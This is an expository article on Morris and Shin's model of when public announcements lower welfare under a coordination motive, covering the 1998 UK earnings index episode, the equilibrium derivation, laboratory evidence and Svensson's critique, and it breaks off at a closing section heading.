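# The social value of public information when one signal crowds out private judgment

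## Public signals, private signals and the wish to match others

In economics, the social value of public information is what a group gains or loses when all its members receive the same news, such as an official statistic, a central bank's forecast or a television report. More accurate news generally helps someone who is deciding alone. But in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin proved that when people want their choices to resemble one another's, a more accurate public announcement can leave those choices further from the truth.

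### A pay index and its revisions

An official statistic misled opinion in Britain in 1998. That June the Bank of England raised its interest rate to 7.5 per cent. The official index of average earnings showed pay growth speeding up, which according to The Independent's *Outlook* (1999) helped decide the argument within the Bank's rate-setting committee. In October the Office for National Statistics, which compiled the index, introduced a revised version intended as an improvement. The Government Statistical Service's *Statistical News* (1999) lists the changes, which included replacing industry weights from 1987 with newer ones and moving businesses into their current size bands. The revised figures showed that pay growth had fallen below 4 per cent in early 1998 instead of rising. Opinion changed quickly, and that autumn The Independent's *Outlook* concluded that the June rate rise "shouldn't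 have happened".

The revised figures turned out to be the faulty ones. For private health and social work, a sector with about 800,000 employees, the ONS had relied on five businesses, and the October weights magnified whatever those five reported. Finance had a similar problem. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report* (1999) traced nearly one percentage point of the rise in recorded pay growth between April and May 1998 to two firms. The ONS suspended the index in November and reinstated a repaired version the following March. On the repaired index, pay growth had peaked at 5.7 per cent in June 1998, higher than on either earlier version.

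The Bank of England's *Inflation Report* (1998), published in November, warned that the revised series was hard to reconcile with other evidence, including rising wage settlements and the fall in unemployment during 1997. Yet doubts about the original figures lasted, and early in 1999 The Independent's *How wage inflation has been tamed* still called those figures "questionable".

Morris and Shin cite this episode themselves, though arguably the wrong way round. They mention that flaws in the earnings data had taken the blame for unjustifiably tight credit in the spring and summer of 1998, and their reference is an article in The Economist dated 15 October 1998, the day after the revision. The reinstated index removes much of the ground for that complaint. Paterson and Coyle (1999), in *Calls for further rate cut as pay rises slow*, reported it as a vindication of the June decision. (The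 Bank was more cautious. In May 1999 it still found it hard to know how much weight even the repaired index deserved.)

The episode is weak evidence for a theory. Nobody measured how much firms or traders changed their minds, and people may simply have trusted a figure that was less accurate than they realized. Morris and Shin's claim is more surprising because the announcement in their model can do damage even though everyone knows exactly how accurate it is and reasons correctly.

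### What makes a signal public

In the model, everyone is trying to judge an unknown fact, which Morris and Shin call the state and write as θ (theta). In the British case, the state was the true growth of pay. People observe θ only through signals, each equal to θ plus some error, or noise.

Everyone sees a public signal, y, and knows that everyone else sees it. A private signal, x, reaches only one person, such as a manufacturer's order book or what a recruiter hears from clients. Each private signal has its own error, unrelated to anyone else's, while everyone who uses the public signal is exposed to the same error.

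A signal's precision measures how good it is and equals one divided by the variance, or average squared error, of its noise. The public signal has precision α and a private signal has precision β. If a pay index typically misses by half a percentage point, its variance is 0.25 and its precision is 4. If a recruiter's own impression typically misses by a full point, its precision is only 1, because doubling the typical error divides the precision by four.

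Official figures have limited precision even when statisticians do their work well. To count jobs, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys almost 120,000 businesses and government bodies every month, and once a year it checks the result against unemployment-insurance filings, which cover nearly the whole workforce. Baker (2026) reports in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* that this check took 598,000 jobs off recorded growth for the year to March 2024 and 898,000 off the following year. The preliminary correction for the year to March 2026 was only 79,000.

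The theory depends on the second half of the definition of a public signal, that people know others see it too. Suppose a manager tells each of twenty employees, separately and in confidence, that the firm may move offices. All twenty have the news, but none can count on the others having it. If the manager reads the same sentence aloud at a meeting, each employee knows it, knows that the rest know it, knows that the rest know that everyone knows it, and so on. Economists and philosophers call this common knowledge. It changes what each employee can predict about the others, even though it adds nothing to what anyone knows about the offices. Morris and Shin point to work by the political scientist Michael Chwe, who found that advertisers pay more per viewer to reach a large audience. The goods they advertise at those prices tend to be ones people use socially, so buyers care who else has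 seen the advertisement.

Public and private signals are more clearly separated in the model than in practice. For example, two recruiters who read the same trade newsletter form private impressions that share an error. Morris and Shin acknowledge this and report that correlated errors have qualitatively similar effects in a two-person version of the model.

### The wish to match others

The other ingredient is a reason to care what everyone else does. The standard illustration is from John Maynard Keynes. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), he compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. A sensible competitor therefore ignores her own taste. She also can't just pick the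 faces she thinks most people find prettiest, because the other competitors are trying to predict one another's picks too. She has to estimate what average opinion expects average opinion to be, and Keynes suspected that some players carried this reasoning further, to the fourth or fifth degree or higher.

Keynes thought it was sensible for professional investors to behave this way. If an investor believes an investment is worth 30 but expects the market to price it at 20 in three months' time, it makes no sense for her to pay 25 for it today. She also risks her reputation by going against the crowd, because the boards and committees that employ her will judge her harshly if she loses and put it down to rashness if she wins. Keynes argued that experts mostly don't correct the errors of the ignorant because other activities pay better, such as predicting those errors slightly ahead of everyone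 else.

Economists now use "beauty contest" for any situation in which people try to guess what others will choose, even if they also care about the truth, as they do in Morris and Shin's model. Each person in the model wants an action close to both the state and the actions of others. A number r, between 0 and 1, gives the weight on matching others, which is called the coordination motive. At r = 0 a person cares only about being right, while for Keynes's newspaper readers r is at or near 1. Suppose a forecaster with r = 0.5 believes that pay is growing at 5 per cent but expects her colleagues' forecasts to average 4 per cent. Her best choice is to announce 4.5 per cent, even though she thinks that number is wrong.

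### Why more news can hurt a group

A person acting alone never loses, on average, from free information if she knows how precise it is, because she can ignore it when she doesn't expect it to help. The recruiter with a private impression of precision 1 who is offered an index of precision 4 should put four fifths of her weight on the index and one fifth on her own impression. Her combined estimate then has a precision of 5, higher than either source alone. The index may still mislead her in a particular month, and she can lose out if she misjudges its precision.

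The argument depends on the recruiter being free to ignore the news, but she cannot make other people ignore it. Once the index is published, her colleagues read it and move their estimates towards it. If she wants to stay near them, she has to move hers too, by more than the index's precision would justify. They are making the same calculation about her. Relying on the index is still her best choice given what everyone else is doing, so no one is making a mistake. But publication has changed what everyone else is doing, and the guarantee for a lone recruiter does not cover that change.

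The harm comes from error in the index, which pushes everyone who relies on it in the same direction, whereas people who misread their own order books err in different directions. Relying on the index also makes each person's independent knowledge count for less than it should. Whether the group ends up worse off overall depends on the precision of the public and private signals and on r. Morris and Shin find that a more precise public signal always helps when people have no private information.

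Earlier economists had studied public signals that contain no information, which they called sunspots. Such a signal can move an economy because everyone expects everyone else to react to it. A pay index is harder to judge, because any index that gives people true information about pay also gives them a number to coordinate on.

### Worse decisions and a worse view from outside

People who rely too heavily on a public signal may make worse decisions, in that their actions are further from the state. Anyone who watches those actions to learn about the state, such as a central bank following market prices, may also learn less.

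A public signal can make each person's estimate more accurate while making the average of those estimates less accurate. If a thousand firms each estimate pay growth with a typical error of two percentage points, and their errors are unrelated, an observer who averages the estimates will typically be off by only about 0.06 of a point, because the errors largely cancel. If a statistics office then publishes a figure that is typically off by half a point, and every firm adopts it, each firm's estimate improves a great deal, but the observer's average is now typically off by half a point as well. Morris and Shin make a related point about a policymaker who wants the average action, rather than each person's action, to be close to the state. With a large population, such a policymaker would like people to rely mostly on their private signals. They call this example rather simplistic because it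 assumes that private errors are unrelated.

Leaning on the published figure can also harm people's decisions without hiding their private information from observers. An observer who knew precisely how heavily people leaned on the figure could subtract its influence and work out what they knew privately. Real observers seldom know that weight precisely.

The British pay figures are a small example of the observer's problem. The Bank of England could tell that something was wrong with the revised index because settlements and other surveys disagreed with it. Another of its measures, wages and salaries in the national accounts, was a less useful check than it looked, because the ONS estimated the quarterly path of that series partly from the earnings index itself. The Bank noted that the two might come to look more similar as revisions arrived. Had they done so, the agreement would have come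 partly from the index's use in the other series.

### Cascades and lost insurance

Shared information can do harm in other ways, and two are easy to confuse with this one. The first is the information cascade, which Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described in 1992. Suppose farmers choose one after another between wheat and barley. Each has a private tip that is right somewhat more often than wrong, and each can see what earlier farmers planted but not what tips they had. The first two plant wheat. The third has a tip in favour of barley, but two choices for wheat outweigh one tip against, so she plants wheat. The fourth knows that the third would have planted wheat whatever her tip, so he learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. Every later farmer also plants wheat, even if the first two tips were wrong and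 barley was the better choice.

Private knowledge goes to waste here as well, and Morris and Shin describe the two lines of work as complementary. But each farmer wants only the better seed and has no wish to match the others. Their knowledge is wasted because they choose in order and a planted field reveals so little about the tip that led to the choice. In the Morris-Shin model everyone acts at once, and people neglect what they know because they want to coordinate.

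The second is an effect that Jack Hirshleifer described in 1971, in which news that arrives early prevents people from insuring each other. Two farmers in neighbouring valleys know that a flood will ruin one of them, but not which one. Both would sign an agreement to share the loss. If a forecaster names the valley before they do, the lucky farmer has no reason to sign, and the other bears the whole loss. Both now have more accurate beliefs, and neither has neglected any private information, but they have lost the chance to share the risk. Risk sharing plays no part in Morris and Shin's result.

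### Where the paper came from

When Morris and Shin were writing, official opinion strongly favoured disclosure. After the financial turmoil of the late 1990s, the International Monetary Fund and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, called on governments and financial firms to publish more. Morris and Shin prepared the first version of their paper for a conference on the transparency of monetary policy, held in Frankfurt in October 2000 by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and a research centre. The Bundesbank issued it as a discussion paper, *Welfare effects of public information*. In the abstract, Shin and Morris (2000) proposed to test the presumption that more disclosure is always better.

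By July 2001 the paper had been retitled *The CNBC Effect*, after the American business-news channel. In that version, Morris and Shin (2001) widened the question from official bodies to the media and to market participants whom everyone watches. The title no longer mentioned CNBC when the American Economic Review published the paper in December 2002, but the concern with official statistics remained. One of the paper's examples is Australia, which had switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because the noise in the monthly ones was unsettling financial markets.

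## Why people give a public signal more weight than its accuracy deserves

Morris and Shin prove their result with a small game. Each member of a very large population picks a number, and person i's payoff from picking a_i is

u_i = −(1 − r)(a_i − θ)² − r(L_i − L̄)

L_i is the average squared distance between her number and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of L_i over the whole population. So she loses by missing the state θ and by being further from everyone else's numbers than people typically are. Subtracting L̄ makes the matching zero-sum, so whatever one person gains by being close to the others, the others collectively lose. This matters a great deal for whether society ends up worse off, but it doesn't change what anyone chooses, because one person in a vast population can't move L̄.

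Her best choice is then a weighted average:

a_i = (1 − r)E_i(θ) + rE_i(ā)

where ā is the average of everyone's actions and E_i means person i's best estimate, given what she has seen. The forecaster who announced 4.5 per cent while believing 5 was following this rule, with r = 0.5.

People face a conflict between accuracy and agreement only when each of them knows something that the others don't. If everybody knew θ, everybody would choose it, and they would be both right and in agreement. If everybody had only the public signal y, everybody would choose y.

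### Solving for the weights

Now give each person a private signal x_i of precision β alongside the public signal of precision α, and suppose that nobody has any other information about θ. Her best estimate weights each signal by its precision:

E_i(θ) = (αy + βx_i)/(α + β)

How she should act depends on how the others act, so Morris and Shin start from a guess about the others and look for the one that confirms itself. Suppose everyone else puts weight k on the private signal and 1 − k on the public one. Private errors cancel across a large population, so the average action is kθ + (1 − k)y. She doesn't know θ, so she puts her own estimate in its place, and her best response becomes

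a_i = (1 − r + rk)E_i(θ) + r(1 − k)y

Her private signal enters only through E_i(θ), where it has weight β/(α + β). Its total weight in her action is therefore β(1 − r + rk)/(α + β). Everyone else is in the same position, so in equilibrium this must equal the k that she attributed to them. Solving for k gives

k = β(1 − r)/(α + β(1 − r))

Someone who cared only about accuracy would give their private signal a weight of β/(α + β). In equilibrium, β(1 − r) replaces β in this fraction, so people act as though their private signals were less precise than they know them to be.

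If α = β = 1, the two signals are equally accurate, so accuracy alone warrants a weight of one half on each. But with r = 3/4, the equilibrium weight on the private signal, k, is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, and the public signal gets the other 0.8. The public signal also gets more weight than its accuracy warrants when it is the less precise of the two. If the private signal is four times as precise, accuracy alone warrants a weight of 0.2 on the public signal, but with r = 3/4 it gets 0.5.

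Suppose the official index shows pay growth of 4 per cent and a forecaster's own evidence points to 6. Her evidence is as precise as the index, so she thinks growth is 5 per cent. She expects other forecasters' private evidence to average 5 too, since that is her best guess of the truth. If they put a weight of 0.8 on the index, she expects them to announce 4.2 on average. Her best announcement is a quarter of 5 plus three quarters of 4.2, which is 4.4. Announcing 5 instead would lower her expected payoff by 0.36, the square of the difference between 5 and 4.4.

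### Guesses about other people's guesses

The forecaster's private evidence helps her estimate θ, but it helps her predict her colleagues only to the extent that they have evidence about θ too. The index helps her predict them much more directly, because she knows they have all read it.

Her own estimate is 5. To guess her colleagues' average estimate, she notes that they have all seen the published figure of 4 and that their private evidence probably averages 5, so their estimates should average 4.5. But her colleagues are also trying to guess one another's estimates. She thinks a typical colleague has private evidence of 5 and estimates growth at 4.5, so that colleague would expect everyone else's estimates to average 4.25. Repeating this step gives 4.125. The weight on her private evidence falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on, and the guesses approach the published figure.

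In general, the private signal's weight in the nth guess of this kind is β/(α + β) raised to the power n. Morris and Shin show that a person's best action is a weighted sum of the whole sequence:

a_i = (1 − r) × [own estimate + r × (guess of the average estimate) + r² × (guess of others' guess of it) + …]

With r = 3/4, the forecaster puts a weight of 1/4 on her own estimate, 3/16 on her guess of the average estimate, 9/64 on the next guess, and so on. Her private evidence therefore gets a weight of 0.125 through the first term, 0.047 through the second and 0.018 through the third, and the total over the full series is 0.2. Matching coefficients gives the same answer. This derivation also rules out any other equilibrium, because it doesn't assume that people use fixed weights.

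The law of iterated expectations implies that a person's best guess of her own best guess is just her best guess. Average opinion doesn't obey the same rule when people have different information, and Morris and Shin trace the overreaction to this failure. If average opinion did obey it, the forecaster's estimate, her guess of the average estimate and every later guess would all be 5, and she would use the weights that accuracy warrants. Morris and Shin cite work by Dov Samet (1998) as evidence that the drift towards public information is a general feature of such settings. They also find overreaction in a version of the game where signals take only two values, so the result doesn't depend on bell-shaped errors.

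Forecasters can give the public signal too much weight without anyone making a mistake, and an agreement to do otherwise wouldn't hold. Suppose they agreed to give the public and private signals half the weight each, as their accuracy warrants. A forecaster who expected the others to keep the agreement would do best to put a weight of 0.31 on her private signal. If she expected them all to have worked that out and moved to 0.31, her best weight would be 0.24. Repeating this reasoning lowers the weight further, until everyone settles at 0.2.

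The same mechanism may slow the economy's response to news. Morris and Shin mention Michael Woodford's argument that many economic series may be persistent because people's beliefs about others' beliefs change more slowly than their beliefs about the economy itself.

### Where the wish to match comes from

The coordination motive can arise without a taste for conformity or a fear of looking foolish alone. Morris and Shin point out that the same best-response rule describes prices in the "island economy", a model that Edmund Phelps and Robert Lucas developed around 1970. Sellers on each island supply more when the local price is high relative to their estimate of the average price across all islands. Buyers' demand rises with their estimate of the money supply, θ, and falls with the local price. If b measures how strongly sellers respond and c how strongly buyers respond, the price that clears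 the local market is (1 − r)E_i(θ) + rE_i(average price), with r = b/(b + c). Prices therefore respond to a published money figure more than its accuracy warrants, even though no islander is trying to match anyone else.

The strength of the motive can presumably change over time. In 2001 Paul Krugman suggested that firms making investment decisions were starting to copy the hair-trigger behaviour of financial investors. Morris and Shin interpret this as a possible rise in r, the strength of the motive.

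The weight people give a public signal can also differ between them. In the original game, everyone cares equally about everyone else, but *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (Murayama, 2026) studies people who each want to match particular others. In one example, Bob and Carol want to match each other and Ann wants to match Bob, but neither Bob nor Carol cares what Ann does. Suppose the signals are equally precise, Bob and Carol put a weight of 3/4 on matching, and Ann puts only 1/4 on it. Murayama's formula then gives Bob and Carol a weight of 0.8 on the public signal, as before, and Ann a weight of 0.6. If everyone put only 1/4 on matching, Ann's weight on the public signal would be 0.57. It is higher here because she wants to match Bob, who relies heavily on that signal. In general, a person's weight on the public signal rises with the number and strength of her links to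 others, including indirect ones, although longer chains count for less.

### When people want to differ

The overreaction depends on people wanting to be close to one another. Managers deciding how much their firms should produce often want the reverse. Each would like to produce more when demand is strong, but less if she expects her rivals to flood the market. Morris and Shin represent cases like this with the rule

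a_i = E_i(θ) − ρE_i(ā)

where ρ (rho) is a positive number. The private signal's share of the total weight is then β(1 + ρ)/(α + β(1 + ρ)), which is the earlier formula for k with −ρ in place of r. With equally precise signals and ρ = 1, people put two thirds of their weight on private information and one third on public information. They now overreact to what they alone know.

The same reasoning about other people's guesses can also lead people to give a public signal less weight. When a trade newspaper reports strong demand, a manager knows that her rivals have read the report and will expand too, which makes her own expansion less profitable. If the news comes from her own order book, she can expect a weaker response from them.

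Morris and Shin's other illustration is a problem that Roy Radner analysed in 1962, in which two members of a team share a single goal. Their joint loss includes a term that grows with the product of their errors, so they lose most when both are wrong in the same direction. Errors in a shared signal push both members the same way, so they do best by relying on their separate information more than either would when deciding alone.

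### Measuring the weights in the laboratory

Measuring k is hard outside a laboratory because an observer seldom knows what each person has seen privately. In a laboratory, the experimenter supplies both signals. Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information*, ran a two-player version of the game with 288 participants, mostly students in Strasbourg. In each period the software paired players at random and drew a state between 50 and 450. Each player saw a private signal and a common signal, both within 10 of the state and equally precise, and knew which was which. In the version with r = 0.5, each player started with 200 points and chose a number. She lost the squared distance from that number to the state, plus the squared distance from it to her partner's number. Afterwards she learned the true state and her partner's choice. Players earned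 €24 on average for a session of about 90 minutes.

The experimenters estimated k by regression from the players' choices. *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2013) adds a treatment with r = 0.75 and compares the average weights from the later rounds with the theoretical weights. Based on accuracy alone, the private signal would deserve a weight of 0.5 in every row.

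| Coordination motive (r) | Observed private weight | Equilibrium private weight (k) | Best response to people who use 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.25 |

When players had no reason to match each other, they weighted the two signals almost exactly as their accuracy warranted. As the coordination motive (r) grew, they shifted towards the public signal, but by less than the equilibrium predicts. The shift was roughly a third of the predicted size at r = 0.25 and r = 0.5, and about half at r = 0.75 and r = 1. The overreaction is therefore real, at least among students in a laboratory, although at r = 0.25 some of the statistical tests could not distinguish it from no reaction at all.

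Practice in an earlier game seems to matter, although players didn't move towards equilibrium over 20 or 30 rounds at r = 0.25 or r = 0.5. Those who had just played ten rounds of a pure matching game (r = 1) with both signals gave their private signal an average weight of 0.415 in the first half of the r = 0.5 treatment, compared with 0.479 for those who had played the matching game with only one signal. Professional forecasters and traders have years of experience at predicting one another, so the student averages may understate how strongly they react to a public signal, though that is a guess.

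In the pure matching game, both players could have scored the maximum 100 points every time by choosing the common signal and ignoring everything else. Yet only one of the twelve groups in the later set of sessions coordinated fully. Players who saw only the common signal averaged 92 points. In other sessions, players at a similar stage who also had private signals averaged 77, apparently because they kept using private information that was of no use to them.

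### How far ahead people think

One explanation is that people don't follow the chain of guesses very far, an idea Rosemarie Nagel's experiments made familiar in the 1990s. In a typical game of the kind she studied, each participant picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasoned all the way through, they would all choose 0. Someone who expects the others to choose at random, averaging 50, picks 33, and someone who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22. Most people stop after one to three such steps.

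Cornand and Heinemann apply the same idea to the two signals. Level-1 players ignore the other players and weight the signals by accuracy alone. Players at each higher level respond optimally to players one level below. At r = 0.75, the weights on the private signal for the first four levels are 0.5, 0.31, 0.24 and 0.22, with each step closing five eighths of the remaining gap to the equilibrium weight of 0.2. Players at any finite level therefore give the public signal less weight than they would in equilibrium. The average observed at r = 0.75 was close to level 2, while the averages at r = 0.25 and r = 0.5 were below level 2. Cornand and Heinemann describe Baeriswyl and Cornand's experiment on central-bank disclosure as a similar case, in which choices cluster around level 2.

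Another possible explanation is that people misjudge what others believe. Cornand and Heinemann tested this by asking some players to estimate the state and their partner's estimate of it. Correct reasoning puts a weight of 0.5 on the private signal for the first estimate and 0.25 for the second. Players who answered before playing any coordination game used 0.51 for the state, which is about right, but 0.43 for their partner's estimate, which is far too high. They barely took into account that their partner had seen the common signal but not their private one. Players who answered at the end of a session did much better, with an average weight of 0.28 for their partner's estimate.

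This error explains only part of the shortfall. Cornand and Heinemann calculated how each group would have played if its members had made the measured error about others' beliefs and then reasoned without limit. In 22 of 24 groups, the actual weight on private information was higher than they calculated. The abstract of the published version, Cornand and Heinemann (2013), *Measuring agents’ reaction to private and public information*, nonetheless stresses the error about beliefs and leaves out levels of reasoning. In a newer experiment, reported in *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition*, players also decided how much attention to give each source. The coordination motive drew their attention and actions towards the public signal, but more weakly than predicted, partly because they neglected public disclosures and partly because they reasoned only a few steps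 ahead.

An average close to level 2 is weak evidence that individuals reason in two steps, since many mixtures of behaviour would produce it. At r = 0.75, Cornand and Heinemann found that 22 per cent of players gave the two signals about equal weight and only 8 per cent were near the level-2 weight. About a quarter gave the public signal more weight than equilibrium requires, and half of them ignored their private signal altogether. Another 14 per cent gave their private signal more than half the weight.

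Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009), in *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games*, tested levels of reasoning person by person. Of their 60 participants at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, 19 played a version close to the Morris-Shin game. They played in groups of four for 60 rounds, ten at each of six values of r from 0.15 to 0.95. The researchers divided each player's choices into blocks of five rounds and checked whether any level, or equilibrium, came close to describing each block. By their count, 27 of the 228 blocks fitted, and in 17 of those the player was choosing roughly the midpoint between the two signals. A player who assumed that the others had seen the same private signal as she had would choose the midpoint however many steps she reasoned.

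Levels of reasoning predicted players' choices far better in versions where both signals were public and players aimed at half of the average action, which is closer to Nagel's game. Around nine players in ten followed some level when r was 0.95. People seem able to think a step or two ahead about others who see what they see, but struggle when they have to imagine what others have seen. The published version, Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2014), *Level-k reasoning in a generalized beauty contest*, keeps the finding that levels of reasoning predict well when information is symmetric and the coordination motive is strong.

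The average weights from this experiment broadly agree with the Strasbourg results. Players usually gave private information more weight than in equilibrium, but the size of the gap was erratic. It was 25 percentage points at r = 0.15 and only 2 points at r = 0.5 and r = 0.65, although even there individual choices were scattered widely around the prediction. When two signals nearly coincide, a tiny change in a player's number implies a huge change in the weight she appears to use, so a few such rounds can distort an average. With only 19 players, the differences between values of r are weak evidence.

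### What shallow reasoning does to the welfare result

A noisy announcement should do less damage if people rely on public signals less than Morris and Shin assumed, and Cornand and Heinemann calculated how much less. When everyone stops at level 2 or below, a more precise public signal always brings actions closer to the state on average. Level-2 players rely on the signal too heavily, but they don't make things worse by reacting to other people's overreliance. Harm first becomes possible at level 3, when r is above about 0.6 and private signals are much more precise than the public one. Even then, people can be worse off with the public signal than without it only if their private signals are more than 1.6 times as precise.

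Real populations mix different levels of reasoning, so Cornand and Heinemann repeated the calculation with the mixtures they had observed in the laboratory. Greater public precision helped in every one, but this depended largely on players whose weights fitted no level of reasoning, such as those who ignored their private signals or relied on them almost entirely. Without those players, greater public precision did harm for some combinations with r above 0.75 and private signals more than twenty times as precise as the public one. A small share of people playing the equilibrium strategy is also enough to bring the harm back if everyone else at least weighs the signals by their accuracy. Financial markets probably contain more equilibrium players than a student laboratory does, and fewer people who choose haphazardly.

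The calculation also assumes that people reason to the same depth however precise the signals are, but the Strasbourg and Charlotte experiments both used equally precise signals. Dale and Morgan varied precision in *Experiments on the Social Value of Public Information* (2012) and found that players put an inefficiently high weight on a public signal of low accuracy. Morris and Shin warned about this behaviour, but people may simply be bad at discounting imprecise information of any kind, whether or not they want to coordinate.

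Boun My, Cornand and dos Santos Ferreira (2017), in *Public information and the concern for coordination*, obtained a different result in a related game. Their players mostly behaved as the theory predicts, but when private information was very precise compared with public information, the public signal was less of a focal point than expected. The games are not identical, so both findings could be right. But the experiments give conflicting evidence about how people behave when the public signal is poor and private signals are good, which is when an announcement is most likely to do harm.

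## When a more precise announcement lowers welfare

An announcement can leave people worse off in the Morris-Shin model only if it is imprecise compared with what they already know. The equilibrium weights determine how imprecise it must be. Morris and Shin define welfare as the average payoff divided by 1 − r. The payoff from matching other people's actions is zero-sum, so it cancels out of the average, and welfare equals minus the average squared distance between people's actions and the state. Agreement in itself therefore adds nothing to welfare, and economists who give it a value reach different conclusions.

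### Worse than silence

Each person's action misses the state by k times her private error plus 1 − k times the public error. The errors are unrelated, so her expected squared miss is k²/β + (1 − k)²/α. Putting in the equilibrium value of k and changing the sign gives expected welfare:

V(α) = −(α + β(1 − r)²)/(α + β(1 − r))²

If people weighted the two signals by accuracy alone, welfare would be −1/(α + β), the highest level possible with this information. The table compares this benchmark with actual welfare for β = 1 and r = 3/4.

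| Public precision (α) | Public weight warranted by accuracy | Public weight in equilibrium | Welfare | Best achievable welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | −1.33 | −0.89 |
| 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −1.25 | −0.80 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −1 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.68 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 | −0.22 | −0.20 |

With no public signal, people rely entirely on their own evidence and welfare is −1. Suppose a statistics office publishes a figure for pay growth with a precision of 1/8. If a forecaster's own evidence is typically off by one percentage point, this figure is typically off by about 2.8. The best weight to give it is one ninth, which would raise welfare to −0.89. But people who want to match one another give it a weight of one third. Tripling the weight multiplies the welfare loss from the figure's error by nine, from 0.10 to 0.89. Private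 errors add another 0.44, so welfare falls to −1.33.

Welfare returns to −1 when the figure's precision reaches 1/2. At that point people give the figure exactly twice the weight its accuracy warrants, as they do at the break-even point for any β and any r above one half. The expected squared miss is a quadratic function of the public weight and is smallest at the warranted weight, so doubling that weight produces the same expected squared miss as ignoring the signal. Publication is therefore worse than silence when people more than double the warranted weight, which happens when α is below the hurdle precision, β(2r − 1).

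### When improving a signal does harm

A statistics office that already publishes a figure faces a different choice, which is whether to make it more accurate. The effect of a small improvement is the derivative of V:

V′(α) = (α − (2r − 1)(1 − r)β)/(α + β(1 − r))³

This is negative when α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r), so a more precise signal then lowers welfare. At r = 3/4 the threshold is 1/8, which is where welfare in the table is lowest.

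Greater precision reduces the error in the public signal but also leads people to rely on it more. Raising α from 1/16 to 1/8 halves the variance of the public error but raises the weight on the public signal from 0.2 to 0.33. As a result, the public error's contribution to the average squared miss grows from 0.64 to 0.89. The contribution of private errors falls by less, from 0.64 to 0.44, so the average squared miss rises. When α is above 1/8, the gain in accuracy from further precision outweighs the effect of the extra reliance.

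A more precise announcement cannot lower welfare when r is one half or less. People give a public signal at most 1/(1 − r) times the weight it warrants, and they come closest to that limit when the signal is very weak. The limit exceeds two only if r is above one half.

| Coordination motive (r) | α/β below which a better signal does harm | α/β below which silence is better | Lowest possible welfare when β = 1 |
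|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.20 | −1.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.50 | −1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.80 | −2.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | −25.3 |

As r, the strength of the coordination motive, approaches 1, a more precise public signal lowers welfare over a shrinking range of precision, but the range over which people would be better off with no signal grows. People with such a strong motive to coordinate ignore nearly all their private evidence, so their actions are about as accurate as the public signal. Almost any improvement in the signal therefore helps them, though they might have been better off never seeing it.

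Morris and Shin concluded from this shape that if an official body can choose any precision up to some limit at no cost, it should publish either nothing or the most accurate figure it can. If precision is expensive, publishing nothing may often be best. As a rule of thumb, they suggested that when the private sector is well informed, officials should publish nothing unless they are confident that their information is very precise. More precise private signals always raise welfare in the model, but they also raise the precision that a public signal needs to be worth publishing.

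### Svensson's objection

The result became widely known as a warning against openness. The Economist reported on it in July 2004 under the headline "It's not always good to talk". Several economists had challenged the result by changing the model, but Lars Svensson kept the original. In *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con* (2006), he used the same welfare formula to examine how likely the harmful cases were, and argued that the model favoured openness.

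A more precise public signal can lower welfare only if r exceeds one half, meaning that people care more about matching others than about being right. Even then, (2r − 1)(1 − r) is never greater than 1/8, so the variance of the public signal's noise must be more than eight times that of a private signal. The threshold is lowest, and most favourable to Morris and Shin, when r is 3/4. It rises to 10⅔ when r is 5/8 or 7/8. Svensson thought so noisy a public signal extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on collecting and analysing data than any private forecaster does. He also complained that the boundary of the harmful region in Morris and Shin's diagram was misleadingly flat, which made the region look bigger than it is.

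(An eightfold variance sounds more extreme than it is. It corresponds to a typical error about 2.8 times as large. That would still be a poor showing for an official forecast of the whole economy, but perhaps not for a central bank's opinion on share prices.)

Svensson proposed equal precision as a cautious benchmark. A public signal leaves people worse off than silence only if they give it more than twice the weight its precision justifies. When it is as precise as a private signal, the right weight is one half, so people are better off than with silence unless they give it all the weight. The Strasbourg students had equally precise signals, so on this measure they could rely on the common signal as heavily as they liked without doing worse than if they had ignored it.

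He also objected to comparing disclosure with silence. Svensson (2003) had already made this point in *Comment on Jeffrey D. Amato and Hyun Song Shin*, a discussion of a related model of monetary policy given at a conference in Basel. Government agencies and private forecasters publish a great deal whatever the central bank does, so α is never zero. Further disclosure can therefore raise welfare at a lower level of total public precision. With β = 1 and r = 3/4 again, existing public information with a precision of 1/16 puts welfare at −1.28. Further disclosure then leaves people better off once total public precision passes 0.22, compared with 0.5 when they start with no public information. If existing precision is 1/8 or more, any increase raises welfare.

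Svensson argues that the cost of precision doesn't justify caution either. If more precision costs more, and a central bank has optimally chosen a positive level of it, then welfare must still be rising with precision at that level, because otherwise the bank would be paying to make people worse off.

In the 2003 comment, Svensson also wondered whether real firms could reason about what others think that others think. They might stop after a few steps, which would reduce the weight on public information, or they might assume that everyone beyond that point believes the published figure, which would increase it. He saw no reason to think either was more plausible. The later experiments mostly suggest that people stop after a few steps, at least when the participants are students.

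### What Morris and Shin conceded

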